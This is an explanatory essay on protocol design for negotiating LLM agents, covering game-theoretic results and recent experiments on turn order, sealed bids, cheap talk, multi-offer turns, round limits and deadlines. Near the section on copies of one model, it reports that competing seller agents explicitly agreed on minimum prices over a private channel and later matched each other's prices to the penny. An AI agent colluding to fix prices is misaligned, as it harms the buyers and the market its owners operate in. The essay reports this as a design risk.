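John Nash's demand game of 1953 is the simplest simultaneous version of the bicycle sale. Both agents know that the surplus is 60, and each demands a share without seeing the other's demand. Each agent gets what it demanded if the demands total 60 or less; otherwise, neither gets anything. A seller who demands 35 and a buyer who demands 25 trade at 75.

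Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 60 is an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its own demand alone, so 59 and 1 is as stable as 30 and 30. Both agents demanding the full 60 is also an equilibrium, even though they get nothing, because neither can earn anything while the other demands 60. In another equilibrium, each agent tosses a coin between demanding 20 and demanding 40. A demand of 20 always succeeds and a demand of 40 succeeds half the time, so each is worth 20 on average. A quarter of these negotiations fail, and the agents together get an average of only 40 of the 60.

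Simultaneous demands remove the first-mover advantage, but they allow many equilibria, and each agent has to guess which one the other will play. Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, by contrast, has a single stable division.

Nash had a way to narrow the choice. Suppose the agents are slightly unsure how large the surplus is, so that demands x and y are compatible with probability h(x + y), which falls from 1 to 0 around 60. The seller chooses x to maximise x · h, which requires

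h + x · h′ = 0,

where h′ is the rate at which h changes. The buyer's condition is h + y · h′ = 0. Since h and h′ depend only on the total, they are the same in both conditions, so x = y. As the uncertainty shrinks, both demands approach 30, which gives the benchmark price of 70. The argument assumes that the agents start with some chance of agreeing and that both respond precisely to small risks.

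### Sealed bids when reservation prices are private

Real agents don't know the surplus. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a protocol for this case, in which the seller and the buyer each submit a sealed price. They trade if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, and in the standard version they trade at the midpoint of the two prices.

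Suppose each side's reservation price is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each knows only its own. Both then have a reason to shade their bids. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Applications with Incomplete Information* works out by how much, assuming that each bid rises in a straight line with the bidder's reservation price. Let a seller with reservation price s ask a + c · s. If a buyer with limit v raises its bid b by a small amount Δ, it can trade with more sellers, a gain of (v − b) · Δ/c. It also pays Δ/2 more in all the trades it would have made anyway, which have probability (b − a)/c. At the best bid the gain and the cost are equal, so

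v − b = (b − a)/2, or b = (2/3)v + a/3.

The seller faces the same kind of trade-off. Solving both conditions together gives

seller's ask = (2/3)s + 1/4 and buyer's bid = (2/3)v + 1/12.

The bid reaches the ask only when v − s is at least 1/4, so the agents miss every trade with a smaller gain.

For the bicycle, suppose the range runs from 0 to 120 instead. The seller's reservation price is 40, so it asks 56.7. The buyer's is 100, so it bids 76.7, and they trade at the midpoint, 66.7. A buyer with a reservation price of 65 would bid only 53.3, which is below the ask, and the agents would miss a sale that would have gained them 25 in total.

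With these bids, the agents miss about 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the possible gains, because the trades they miss are the ones with the smallest gains. On the 0–1 scale, the expected gains are 9/64 out of a possible 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, showed that with these values, no equilibrium of any bargaining game that agents enter willingly yields higher expected gains.

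We can compare the sealed bids with two simpler protocols. In the first, one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the seller makes it, its best price is halfway between its own reservation price and the top of the range, which is 80 for the bicycle. If the buyer makes it, its best price is 50. In the second, the operator fixes the price at the middle of the range, as *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) suggests. The table gives the results on the 0–120 scale, averaged over all pairs of reservation prices, including pairs with nothing to gain from a trade.

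| Protocol | Price for the bicycle | Share of worthwhile trades made | Average gain per meeting | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade happens | – | 100% | 20.0 | 100% |
| Sealed bids, straight-line strategies | 66.7 | 56% | 16.9 | 84% |
| One take-it-or-leave-it offer | 80 or 50 | 50% | 15.0 | 75% |
| Fixed price of 60 | 60 | 50% | 15.0 | 75% |

Sealed bids beat a single offer in this example and don't favour either side. But the 84% depends on both agents using the straight-line strategies, and the protocol has many other equilibria. MIT OpenCourseWare describes one in which each agent names the same fixed price if it can accept that price, and otherwise names a price that rules out a deal. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of equilibria, with efficiency ranging from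 the best achievable down to zero, and calls the results discouraging for practical use.

People seem to do better than this range suggests. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports eight experiments in which the subjects captured a large part of the gains and bid roughly in line with the straight-line equilibrium. A designer can't assume that LLM agents will do the same. The strategies also require correct beliefs about the other side's likely reservation prices, whereas under a fixed price an agent need only compare that price with its own limit. According to Kang and Vondrák, a fixed price loses about 9% of the possible gains in the uniform case.

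### A limit on every protocol

Protocols other than sealed bids also miss worthwhile trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no protocol for one buyer and one seller can make every worthwhile trade happen in equilibrium unless it forces some agents to take part at an expected loss or an outsider pays a subsidy. Their theorem assumes that each side's reservation price is private and independent of the other's, that each price could lie anywhere in some range, that the two ranges overlap, and that the agents care only about their expected gains.

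The theorem can cover every protocol because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any protocol, with any number of rounds or messages, a mediator could produce the same outcome by asking both agents privately for their reservation prices, working out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carrying out the result. If an agent could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained in the original protocol by acting as if it had a different reservation price, so the original behaviour would not have been an equilibrium. The proof therefore only has to consider mediators to whom both agents tell the truth.

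A mediator could remove the incentive to lie by charging the buyer 40, the lowest price it could have bid and still bought the bicycle, and paying the seller 100, the highest price it could have asked and still sold. But the mediator would lose 60, which is the whole gain from the trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no scheme can make every worthwhile trade happen without a subsidy. If both reservation prices are spread evenly over 0 to 120, the smallest such subsidy averages 20 per meeting, which equals the average gain from trade.

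Another calculation in the paper leads to the same conclusion. In the uniform case, the trades that any unsubsidised protocol completes must have an average gain of at least 60 on this scale. The average over all worthwhile trades is only 40, so some trades with smaller gains must fail.

The theorem rules out a perfect choice between turns and sealed bids, even with free conversation or a mediator, but it doesn't imply that the losses are large. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best protocol for any given pair of distributions secures at least half of the possible gains, and that no higher guarantee holds in general. The paper also gives the current bounds for tossing a coin to decide who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, which always secures at least 37% of the possible gains and, in the worst known cases, no more than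 about 44%.

A fixed price can secure at least half of the possible gains from trade. Kang and Vondrák show this for cases where the seller's and buyer's reservation prices come from the same distribution, and find that the best fixed price is the average of that distribution. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, gives the same bound when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson showed earlier that fixed prices are essentially the only option if honesty must be each agent's best strategy whatever the other does, and the buyer's payment must go entirely to the seller.

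Some situations fall outside the theorem. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's reservation price is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. With no values in between, trade is worthwhile only when the seller's price is 1 and the buyer's is 3, so a fixed price of 2 completes every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that full efficiency is also possible if the parties are risk-averse enough, though a firm that buys thousands of cheap items has little reason to worry about the risk in each one. Adding traders also helps. Satterthwaite and Williams's *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction* shows that the gap between bids and true values shrinks at least as fast as the number of traders on each side grows, which is one reason for trading in batches.

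### Conceding in rounds

Agents can propose simultaneously and still revise their proposals over several rounds, as in the monotonic concession protocol, which Rosenschein and Zlotkin formalised in 1994. Endriss (2006) sets out the rules in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*. After the first round, each agent must either concede, by making a proposal that is better for the other agent, or repeat its last proposal. They agree when one agent's proposal is at least as good for the other agent as that agent's own proposal. If neither concedes in a round, the talks fail.

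Agents cannot take back concessions, so talks over a finite list of possible prices must end. Software can easily enforce this rule when only price is being negotiated, by letting the seller's price only fall and the buyer's only rise. It would have rejected the $475 offer from the GPT-4o mini buyer that had already offered $480.

The protocol doesn't determine who should concede. The economist Frederik Zeuthen had proposed a rule for that in 1930: the agent with more to lose from a breakdown should give way. An agent's willingness to risk a breakdown is

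Z = (gain from its own proposal − gain from the other's proposal) / gain from its own proposal.

Each agent's Z is what it would lose by giving in, divided by what it would lose if the talks failed. The agent with the lower Z concedes just enough that the other agent then has the lower Z. If the two values are equal, both agents concede.

Suppose the seller proposes 90 for the bicycle and the buyer proposes 60. The seller would gain 50 at its own price and 20 at the buyer's, so its Z is 30/50, or 0.6. The buyer would gain 40 at its own price and 10 at the seller's, so its Z is 30/40, or 0.75. The seller's Z is lower, so it should concede. In whole numbers, the smallest concession that would require the buyer to concede next is a drop to 79, which makes the seller's Z 19/39, or 0.487, and the buyer's 19/40, or 0.475.

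By algebra, Zeuthen's rule means that the agent whose proposal gives the lower product of the two agents' gains always concedes. For the bicycle, the seller concedes because its proposal gives 50 × 10 = 500, while the buyer's gives 20 × 40 = 800. Successive concessions raise the product until it reaches its maximum, at a price of 70. This maximum is the Nash solution, so two agents that follow the rule reach it without a mediator.

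The protocol is weakest in its last round. Suppose the marketplace allows only prices in steps of 20, and the agents have reached 80 and 60. Both proposals give a product of 800, so the rule requires both agents to concede, after which a coin toss settles the price. But only one of them needs to concede for a deal. An agent that expects the other to concede does better by standing firm, since it gets 40 instead of an average of 30. If both stand firm, both get nothing, so this round is a game of chicken. In the equilibrium where both agents use the same strategy, each stands firm with probability 1/3, and the talks fail one time in nine. If the last two prices were 71 and 69, the talks would fail one time in 900. Smaller price steps therefore make failure less likely, though the talks may take more rounds.

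Endriss's lecture *Bilateral Negotiation* (2006) describes a shorter protocol that avoids the problem. Each agent submits one proposal, and the proposal with the higher product of gains wins. For the bicycle, both agents should propose 70. But calculating the products requires both reservation prices, as does Zeuthen's rule. Agents can therefore gain by misreporting their reservation prices, just as they could if a protocol applied the Nash benchmark directly.

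The lecture gives an example of misreporting without money. Two postal workers, Ann and Bob, both have letters for the same two addresses, one twice as far away as the other. They agree that each will take all the letters for one address, and a coin toss decides who gets the shorter trip. The shorter trip saves 4 units of distance and the longer one saves 2, so each expects to save 3. If Bob hides his letter for the nearer address, the agreement with the highest product of their apparent savings sends him there for certain. He delivers the hidden letter on the same trip and saves 4.

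### Making moves simultaneous in software

Messages between programs almost never arrive at the same moment, so the software has to hide the earlier one. The simplest method is a trusted buffer, where the operator's server stores the first move until the second arrives, then releases both together. Lorè and colleagues used this method in their experiment, calling the models one after the other.

A buffer protects the agents only if the operator can't profit from looking inside it. A marketplace that also runs one of the agents could show that agent the other side's bid before it chooses its own. When the agents can't trust the operator, they can use a commit-then-reveal scheme.

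1. Each agent picks its price and a long random number, and sends only a hash of the two together. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a text but nobody can feasibly reverse.
2. When both hashes have arrived, each agent sends its price and random number.
3. Each agent recomputes the other's hash and checks that it matches.

The hash commits the sender to a price, because finding a different price and random number with the same hash is practically impossible. Without the random number, the other agent could work out the price by hashing every plausible price, from 0 to 120, and seeing which one matches.

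The agent that reveals last still has an advantage, because it has already seen the other's price and can refuse to continue. When the sealed bids are 76.7 and 56.7 and the seller reveals first, the buyer learns that it could have bought the bicycle for 56.7 instead of 66.7. If the buyer can claim a technical fault and start again, it could save 10.

A deposit can remove the incentive to back out. Each agent pays it before committing and forfeits it if it doesn't reveal by a deadline. The deposit has to exceed the most that an agent could gain by backing out. With the straight-line strategies on the 0–120 scale, the highest bid is 90 and the lowest ask is 30. An agent could save at most half the difference, which is 30, so a deposit slightly above that is enough. Honest agents that crash also lose their deposits. With a failure rate of 1%, a deposit of 30 costs an agent 0.30 per negotiation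 on average, which is small compared with each side's average gain of 8.4. The forfeited money should go to the other agent, because an operator that kept it could profit from failures.

Both methods hide only the move itself. If an agent's free-text messages hint at its price, or if it answers more slowly when its limit is tight, the other agent can still learn something before choosing.

### Messages before hidden moves

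Agents can also talk before they make their hidden moves. This is called cheap talk when the messages are not binding and sending them does not affect payoffs. In theory, cheap talk can help agents pick one of several equilibria, as in the stag hunt, but it shouldn't help in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each agent does better by defecting whatever the other has promised.

In September 2026, Lorè and colleagues tested cheap talk between LLM agents in repeated games. They used small open-weight versions of Gemma 2, Granite 3.3, Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model played ten rounds against a copy of itself, without knowing how many rounds to expect. The games were the three above and Harmony, in which cooperating is always the better choice. The researchers presented each game in six settings, such as business, teamwork and international relations,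 and ran 19,200 pairs of agents in total. In half of the pairs, each agent wrote one sentence before every round. A buffer released both sentences together, and the agents then chose their actions without seeing each other's choice.

The main measure was how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Messages cut this switching from 63.8% to 18.9% on average. They also made the agents more cooperative and better off. In the table, "cooperate" means deliver, join or yield, depending on the game.

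| Game | Both cooperate, without messages | Both cooperate, with messages | Payoff per round, without | Payoff per round, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 42.2% | 72.3% | 2.34 | 2.74 |
| Chicken | 48.3% | 75.3% | 2.25 | 2.81 |
| Stag hunt | 55.9% | 82.5% | 3.38 | 4.37 |
| Harmony | 57.5% | 83.4% | 3.40 | 4.43 |

In chicken, the share of rounds in which both agents held out fell from 25.2% to 6.4%. The gain in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't contradict the theory, because the agents met repeatedly and could punish cheating in a later round.

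The effect of messages varied widely between models. Switching fell by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but only by 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon. Without messages, 91.5% of the Qwen agents changed their action after every round, even in Harmony, where that makes no sense. Much of the average effect therefore comes from messages correcting odd behaviour in two models. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, 71 became clearly more stable with messages and five became clearly less stable. All five involved Gemma or Falcon in the social or team settings, so changing the wording of a prompt can reverse the effect.

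The agents were also probably not just reaching agreements. In a follow-up, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and changed only the latest message. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message. An unrelated text about the colour of the sky and the number of sides of a square lowered it by 7.4 points. When the researchers labelled the same text as coming from the partner, switching rose by 8.2 points instead. Some of the benefit therefore came from having any text at all, but the agents did react to what their partner seemed to say.

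The results support a round of buffered messages before hidden moves, at least when the agents will meet again. They don't show that buffering is better than talking in turns, because the experiment didn't compare the two. The models were also far smaller than the best ones of late 2026.

### When both agents are copies of one model

Copies of one model may not choose independently when they move at the same time, although most analyses of simultaneous moves assume that the two agents do. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) reports several cases. In one, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a shared software project at the same time. Each could name its own branch, a separate working copy of the code, and 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on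 the same strategy and defected at once, which sharply lowered their payoffs.

Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their model, surrounding software and context. If all three are alike, the agents will make similar choices even when there are countless options, and many are likely to make the same error. In another test, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run 2.4 million requests led to only 117 accepted jobs.

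Similarity does no harm in a stag hunt, where the agents want to match, provided they don't both buy alone. It is most dangerous in chicken, where the agents need to do different things. In the cheap-talk study, 600 Qwen pairs played chicken without messages, and in 583 of them both agents changed their action after every round. Two agents that do this take turns holding out if they start with different actions, and their payoff averages 3 per round. But in 514 of those 583 pairs, the agents both yielded in one round and both held out in the next, which averages only 1.5.

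The agents in a bicycle sale are less alike than these because they have different owners, instructions and limits. Anthropic also expects agents in real use to vary more than its test agents did. But two copies that have haggled to 80 and 60 face nearly the same decision, and they may both hold their price for the same reason.

One remedy is for agents that collide to each wait a random time before trying again, so that the one with the shorter wait moves first. This turns a simultaneous game into a sequential one with a random leader. In chicken, each agent's expected payoff is then 3, the average of 5 and 1, instead of the 1.67 it would get by randomising its move. The delay must come from the operator's random number generator, since copies of one model that choose their own delays may choose the same one. Random delays help only if the second agent can see the first agent's move, so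 they don't work inside a commit-then-reveal scheme.

Random delays prevent collisions much better with two agents than with 30. Suppose an action takes one second to become visible and the operator spreads the delays over a minute. Two agents will then collide about 3% of the time. With 30 agents, at least one pair will almost certainly collide, and the operator would have to spread the delays over nearly five hours to have a 95% chance of avoiding all collisions. Anthropic's report describes no test of random delays, so the argument for them relies on this calculation.

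In chicken, the operator can avoid the wait by tossing a coin to decide which agent should hold out and which should yield, then telling each its role. Neither gains by disobeying, because the agent told to yield would get 0 instead of 1 by holding out, and the agent told to hold out would get 3 instead of 5 by yielding. Before the toss, each agent again expects 3, and the talks don't collapse. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither roles nor delays help, because an agent gains by cheating whatever its role.

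Prompt instructions may be too weak to keep agents in fixed roles. In a later version of the shared software project, Anthropic tried one prompt that prescribed roles and another that put one agent in charge, and neither made much difference. This tested teamwork on a large project rather than a single clash, but it suggests that software should enforce roles wherever it can. A server that gives each agent its own branch name prevents a clash even if the agents don't follow their instructions.

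Anthropic also proposes a shared forum where agents can agree on common practices. Such a forum is riskier among agents that are supposed to compete. In the same set of experiments, three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

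## Setting what a turn may contain and when talks end

In the hidden-move protocols, each move carried a single price. When agents take turns, a message can also carry several offers, a reason for refusing, or a page of argument. The designer has to decide which of these to allow, which of them bind the sender, and when the talks end. The rule for ending talks can matter more than which agent opens. Under standard theory, the price in the bicycle talks changes by almost 50 when the limit rises from two offers to three.

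### One offer or several

If price is the only issue, one offer per turn is enough, because a buyer who receives two prices will take the lower. This changes when there is a second issue, such as the handover date. Suppose the seller would like to keep the bicycle until a new one arrives. Waiting a week is worth 12 to the seller and −4 to the buyer. Waiting two weeks is worth 15 to the seller and −20 to the buyer. The seller doesn't know the buyer's values, so it can't tell which date is best for both of them, but it can work out three offers that are equally good for itself.

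| Handover | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 85 | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| In one week | 73 | 45 | 23 | 68 |
| In two weeks | 70 | 45 | 10 | 55 |

If the seller sends all three, the buyer will prefer the second. The seller's gain is the same in every row, so the offer that is best for the buyer also has the largest surplus. Even if the buyer wants a lower price, the two agents now know which date to bargain over.

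The k-alternating protocol, which Lai and colleagues proposed, builds this into the rules. At each turn an agent may accept one of the offers it has just received, leave the negotiation, or send up to k offers of its own. With k = 1 this is ordinary alternating offers. Sánchez-Anguix, Valero and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains*, tried k = 1, 3, 5 and 7 in simulated negotiations over six issues. As k rose, the agents agreed sooner and their deals came closer to the Nash solution. However, all the agents conceded at the same steady rate, and none tried to exploit what its opponent's offers revealed.

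Making several offers at once also seems to work for people. *Multiple Equivalent Simultaneous Offers (MESOs) Reduce the Negotiator Dilemma* (Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues, 2019) compared presenting a choice of first offers with presenting a single package in six experiments. Offering a choice produced better results for the sender and larger joint gains. Recipients saw it as a more sincere attempt to agree, and the choice was more likely to include a good starting point for them. Program on Negotiation's *The Value of Making Several Offers in Business Negotiations* describes a software company that let clients choose between paying $1 million in 30 days, paying $1.5 million in 120 days, and buying an enhanced version for $1.35 million in 30 days. The company's profits rose, but one company's results can't show that the offers were the cause.

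Making several offers at once reveals more than making a single offer. The bicycle seller's three prices show that it values the first week of waiting at 12 and the second at 3, but not that its limit is 40. If the buyer chooses to wait one week, the seller learns that the first week costs the buyer less than 12 and the second would cost it more than 3.

The seller can also misstate its preferences. If it takes only 5 off the price for a one-week wait, the buyer still slightly prefers paying 80 then to paying 85 today (a gain of 16 against 15), and the seller's gain rises to 52. If it takes only 3 off, the buyer chooses today and the two sides lose the extra surplus of 8 from waiting.

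*An Efficient Protocol for Negotiation over Combinatorial Domains with Incomplete Information* (Li, Vo and Kowalczyk, 2012) proposes a protocol that reveals less. A random device puts the issues in order, say date first and then price. In each round, each agent secretly marks one option. Once both agents have marked the same option, it opens, and they can start marking options for the next issue within it. An agent can switch to another branch whenever the best deal still possible there looks better. When they reach a complete deal, they search for changes that would suit both. Each agent sees only which options have opened, not the other's marks. The drawback of this privacy is that a turn settles at most one issue, so the talks need more turns than a choice between complete packages.

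### Reasons for refusal and free conversation

A buyer that refuses a price of 85 with handover in two weeks could be objecting to the price, the date or both. If it gives a short reason, the seller doesn't have to guess. The prompts in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of repeated talks between several language-model agents, tell each proposer to consider what agents said was missing when they rejected earlier proposals. Such reasons are still cheap talk, so they may be false. A buyer has little reason to lie about a date that suits neither side, but it will call a price too high whether or not it could pay it.

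Free conversation can also bring up terms that the form leaves out. Suppose the seller has an old child seat that is worth nothing to them and 15 to the buyer. A form with fields for price and date has no place for the seat, but one question from the buyer's agent could add 15 to the surplus. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) gives some evidence of such gains from conversation. After two parties reached a deal, a language model interviewed each in confidence and proposed a replacement, which took effect only if both accepted. Both accepted in the large majority of pairs, and participants were more satisfied with the final agreement. In that experiment, though, the parties gave their private information to a neutral model, not to each other.

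When agents talk directly to each other, text can also hurt their results. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models bargain over a price against a simulated opponent in 1,800 negotiations each. In some versions the opponent's messages carried real clues to its attitude, and in others the clues were muted. Every model did worse with the clues, though a perfect bargainer should do at least as well with them. The loss ranged from 0.9% to 6.3% of the surplus, or about 0.5 to 3.8 on the bicycle, and was statistically clear for nine models. Warm messages led the models to concede too much. The loss shrank when the researchers added realistic product details and price histories, perhaps because these gave the models more reliable information.

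Restricting agents to numeric offers doesn't reliably help either side. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ran the same house sale with free text and with numbers only, using four small OpenAI models. The seller's minimum was $225,000 and the buyer's maximum was $235,000. No model's median price differed by more than $500 between the two formats. Some sellers disclosed their minimum early when text was allowed, but two of the models still revealed it with numbers only, by offering it as their price.

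In the supply-contract experiment, by contrast, Liang and Xu found that a numbers-only format raised the buyer's share from 41.9% to 51.3% when GPT-5-mini bargained with itself, but shifted surplus towards sellers with two of Google's models. A designer who bans free text may therefore favour one side without knowing which.

### Separating the binding offer from the text

Suppose the seller offers the bicycle at 70 with handover on Friday, and the buyer's agent replies, "Great, 70 works, I'll collect it on Wednesday." The seller's agent may take this as an acceptance and turn away another buyer, while the buyer's agent may believe both sides have agreed on Wednesday. Under a strict reading there is no deal, because the reply changed one of the terms.

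The usual solution is to split each message into fields that bind the sender and text that doesn't. In TERMS-Bench, each turn contains an action (offer, accept or reject), a price if the action is an offer, and text that can't change the action or the price. The reply about Wednesday would then have to be an offer of 70 with a new date, whatever its wording. An acceptance should identify the offer it accepts by number, particularly when the other side has sent three. The rules should also cover a message that accepts one offer while making another. The software can reject such a message as invalid.

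The format in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* goes further, with a private space for reasoning, a deal field with exactly one option per issue, and a public message that may not contain numbers. The ban on numbers prevents an agent from naming one price in the deal field and another in the message.

A binding price field also lets an owner's software check the price against the owner's limit before an acceptance goes out. Liang and Xu found that the weakest of their three tiers of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the strongest.

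To keep the advantages of conversation, the form can include a field for extra terms. The agents can discuss the child seat freely, but the seller owes it only if the buyer accepts an offer that lists it in that field.

### How a round limit changes power

Capping the number of offers gives power to whoever makes the last one. For example, the last proposer has this power when both agents have a discount factor of 0.9, know each other's limits, and get nothing if neither accepts an offer.

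In a two-round game, agent 1 makes the first offer and agent 2 the second. If the talks reach the second round, agent 2 can take the whole surplus, because agent 1 gets nothing by refusing. Getting the whole surplus in the second round is worth as much to agent 2 as getting 90% of it in the first, so agent 1 has to offer 90% and keeps 10%.

In a three-round game, agent 1 also makes the last offer and could take everything then. Agent 2 would therefore have to offer agent 1 90% of the surplus in the second round and would keep 10%. Getting 10% in the second round is worth the same as getting 9% in the first, so agent 1 offers 9% in the first round and keeps 91%.

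Each extra round repeats the calculation. With n rounds and a common discount factor δ, the first proposer's share is

(1 − (−δ)ⁿ) / (1 + δ).

The minus sign inside the bracket makes the share rise and fall as n alternates between odd and even. The table shows the price of the bicycle when the seller makes the first offer.

| Maximum number of offers | Who makes the last offer | Price, discount factor 0.9 | Price, discount factor 0.99 |
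|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Buyer | 46.0 | 40.6 |
| 3 | Seller | 94.6 | 99.4 |
| 10 | Buyer | 60.6 | 42.9 |
| 11 | Seller | 81.5 | 97.1 |
| No limit | Nobody | 71.6 | 70.2 |

A designer who limits talks to ten offers because ten is a round number leaves the buyer 11 better off than in unlimited talks. The advantage of making the last offer grows when agents are more patient. Shorter rounds therefore increase it, even though they reduce the first-mover advantage in unlimited talks, because the agent with the last offer loses little by waiting.

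These prices assume agents that reason backwards from the end. Some prompts encourage this, such as the one in *MASTraceBench* (2026), which tells each agent to estimate what it could get by rejecting an offer and proposing next. But language models don't always settle as quickly as the theory predicts. Liang and Xu's agents took about three rounds, while the theoretical benchmark averages 1.25. Their strongest models took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 against 2.75) but realised more of the possible surplus before any deduction for delay (98.9% against 91.0%). A very tight limit could therefore cut off useful searching as well as delay.

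### Uncertain endings and default outcomes

The operator could weaken the last offer by ending the talks with a probability of 10% after each refusal, so that nobody knows which offer will be the last. An agent that refuses then keeps 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of its expected gain. With no fixed last round, the formula for unlimited rounds applies with this lower factor, and the price is 73.1 if the seller opens.

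The drawback is that some talks end while a deal is still possible. Agents that need three offers to agree would lose 19% of their sales, because the talks could end after either of the first two refusals. Real agents might settle sooner to avoid that risk. An ending probability of 2% would lose only about 4% of those sales and bring the price to 71.9, but two agents that never agree would then exchange 50 offers on average.

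The operator could instead set a default outcome that takes effect if the agents run out of rounds. If the default is a sale at 70, which gives each side 30, the agent making the last offer can no longer demand more than 30. Working backwards again, the price when the seller opens is 73 with two rounds and 70.3 with three, compared with 46 and 94.6 without the default.

But a fixed price can be wrong for a particular buyer and seller, and this one would force a loss on a buyer whose limit is 65 unless that buyer could leave. Using the midpoint of the last two offers doesn't require a known price, but it rewards extreme demands. If the seller asks 100 and the buyer offers 40, the default price is 70. If the seller then comes down to 80 and the buyer doesn't move, the default falls to 60, so each agent does better by refusing to concede.

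### Why agreements come close to the deadline

People tend to make larger concessions as a deadline approaches, and their agreements cluster near it. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker described this deadline effect in bargaining experiments in 1988. Before the deadline, negotiators lose little by waiting, and the other side might give way first, while an early concession is hard to take back. If they still refuse at the deadline, they lose everything they would have gained from an agreement.

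Programmers often give agents the same pattern deliberately. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues describe "boulware" strategies, which concede almost nothing until the last rounds and then move quickly to the agent's limit. The 1998 formula for time-based offers can produce this. Suppose the buyer's offers rise from 20 to 100 while the seller's fall from 120 to 40. If both concede steadily (k = 1), they meet at 70 after 62.5% of the time. With k = 10, they meet at 70 only after 95% of the time. In a one-minute negotiation, that leaves less than three seconds, so one slow reply would lose the deal.

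### Language models under real-time deadlines

Programmed agents read a clock, but a language model by itself has no sense of time. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) explains that a model observes tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes, not the passing seconds.

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, January 2026) tested negotiations under real-time deadlines. Two copies of a model played a hiring manager and a job candidate, who had to agree on seven issues, including salary, start date and location. Each had a private table of points and an outside option worth 4,500 points. The talks lasted at most 240, 300 or 360 seconds, and each message used up extra time as if spoken at 150 words a minute. In one condition, the agents learned the time limit only at the start. In the other, every message also came with the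 number of seconds left. The study included 100 negotiations for each combination of time limit and condition.

GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the version then used in ChatGPT, reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when it knew only the initial time limit and in 32% when it could see the time left. The offers were worth about the same in both conditions, but the agents accepted them far more often when they could see the countdown.

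When the researchers replaced the clock with a limit of five to nine turns, the same model reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations. The rate was 99% even with only five turns. Agents under the clock had exchanged 6.7 messages on average, mostly without agreeing, so they had enough turns to make a deal but didn't treat any as the last. The comparison isn't perfect, since a turn limit also removes the need to keep messages short.

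The table shows the share of deals for seven of the ten model configurations, averaged over the three time limits.

| Model | Told the limit once | Told the time left each turn | Messages per negotiation, limit told once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 31.3% | 31.7% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3% | 26.7% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0% | 32.3% | 6.7 |
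| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0.0% | 3.7% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.0% | 3.0% | 1.9 |

The countdown made a statistically clear difference in five of the ten configurations. In a second, harder hiring scenario, GPT-5.1-chat-latest never reached a deal without the countdown and reached one in at most 5% of negotiations with it. With the simulated speaking delay removed and a limit of 30 seconds, the countdown still raised the share of deals from 1% to 84%, so the delay didn't cause the main result.

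Repeatedly telling agents to act with urgency, without stating the time left, produced more deals than an exact countdown did. In follow-up tests in May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues told the agents to work out the remaining time themselves before each move. This raised the deal rate from 1.7% to 35.7% for GPT-5.1-chat-latest but slightly lowered it for GPT-5-mini. An operator should give both agents the same cue, since a cue that makes only one of them hurry would probably cost that agent money.

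These models are now at least a year old. In October, *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether newer ones, all with access to a clock, could work for a requested length of time. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in only 4%. *AgentTime* also asked the models how long a finished task had taken. With timestamps and other clues removed from the record, Astra's and Fable's estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.6, and Sol's by a factor of 5.4. The newer models therefore still depend on outside information about time, though Astra uses it well. The test didn't include negotiation, so it doesn't show how many deals these models would miss.

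### Slow models and shared clocks

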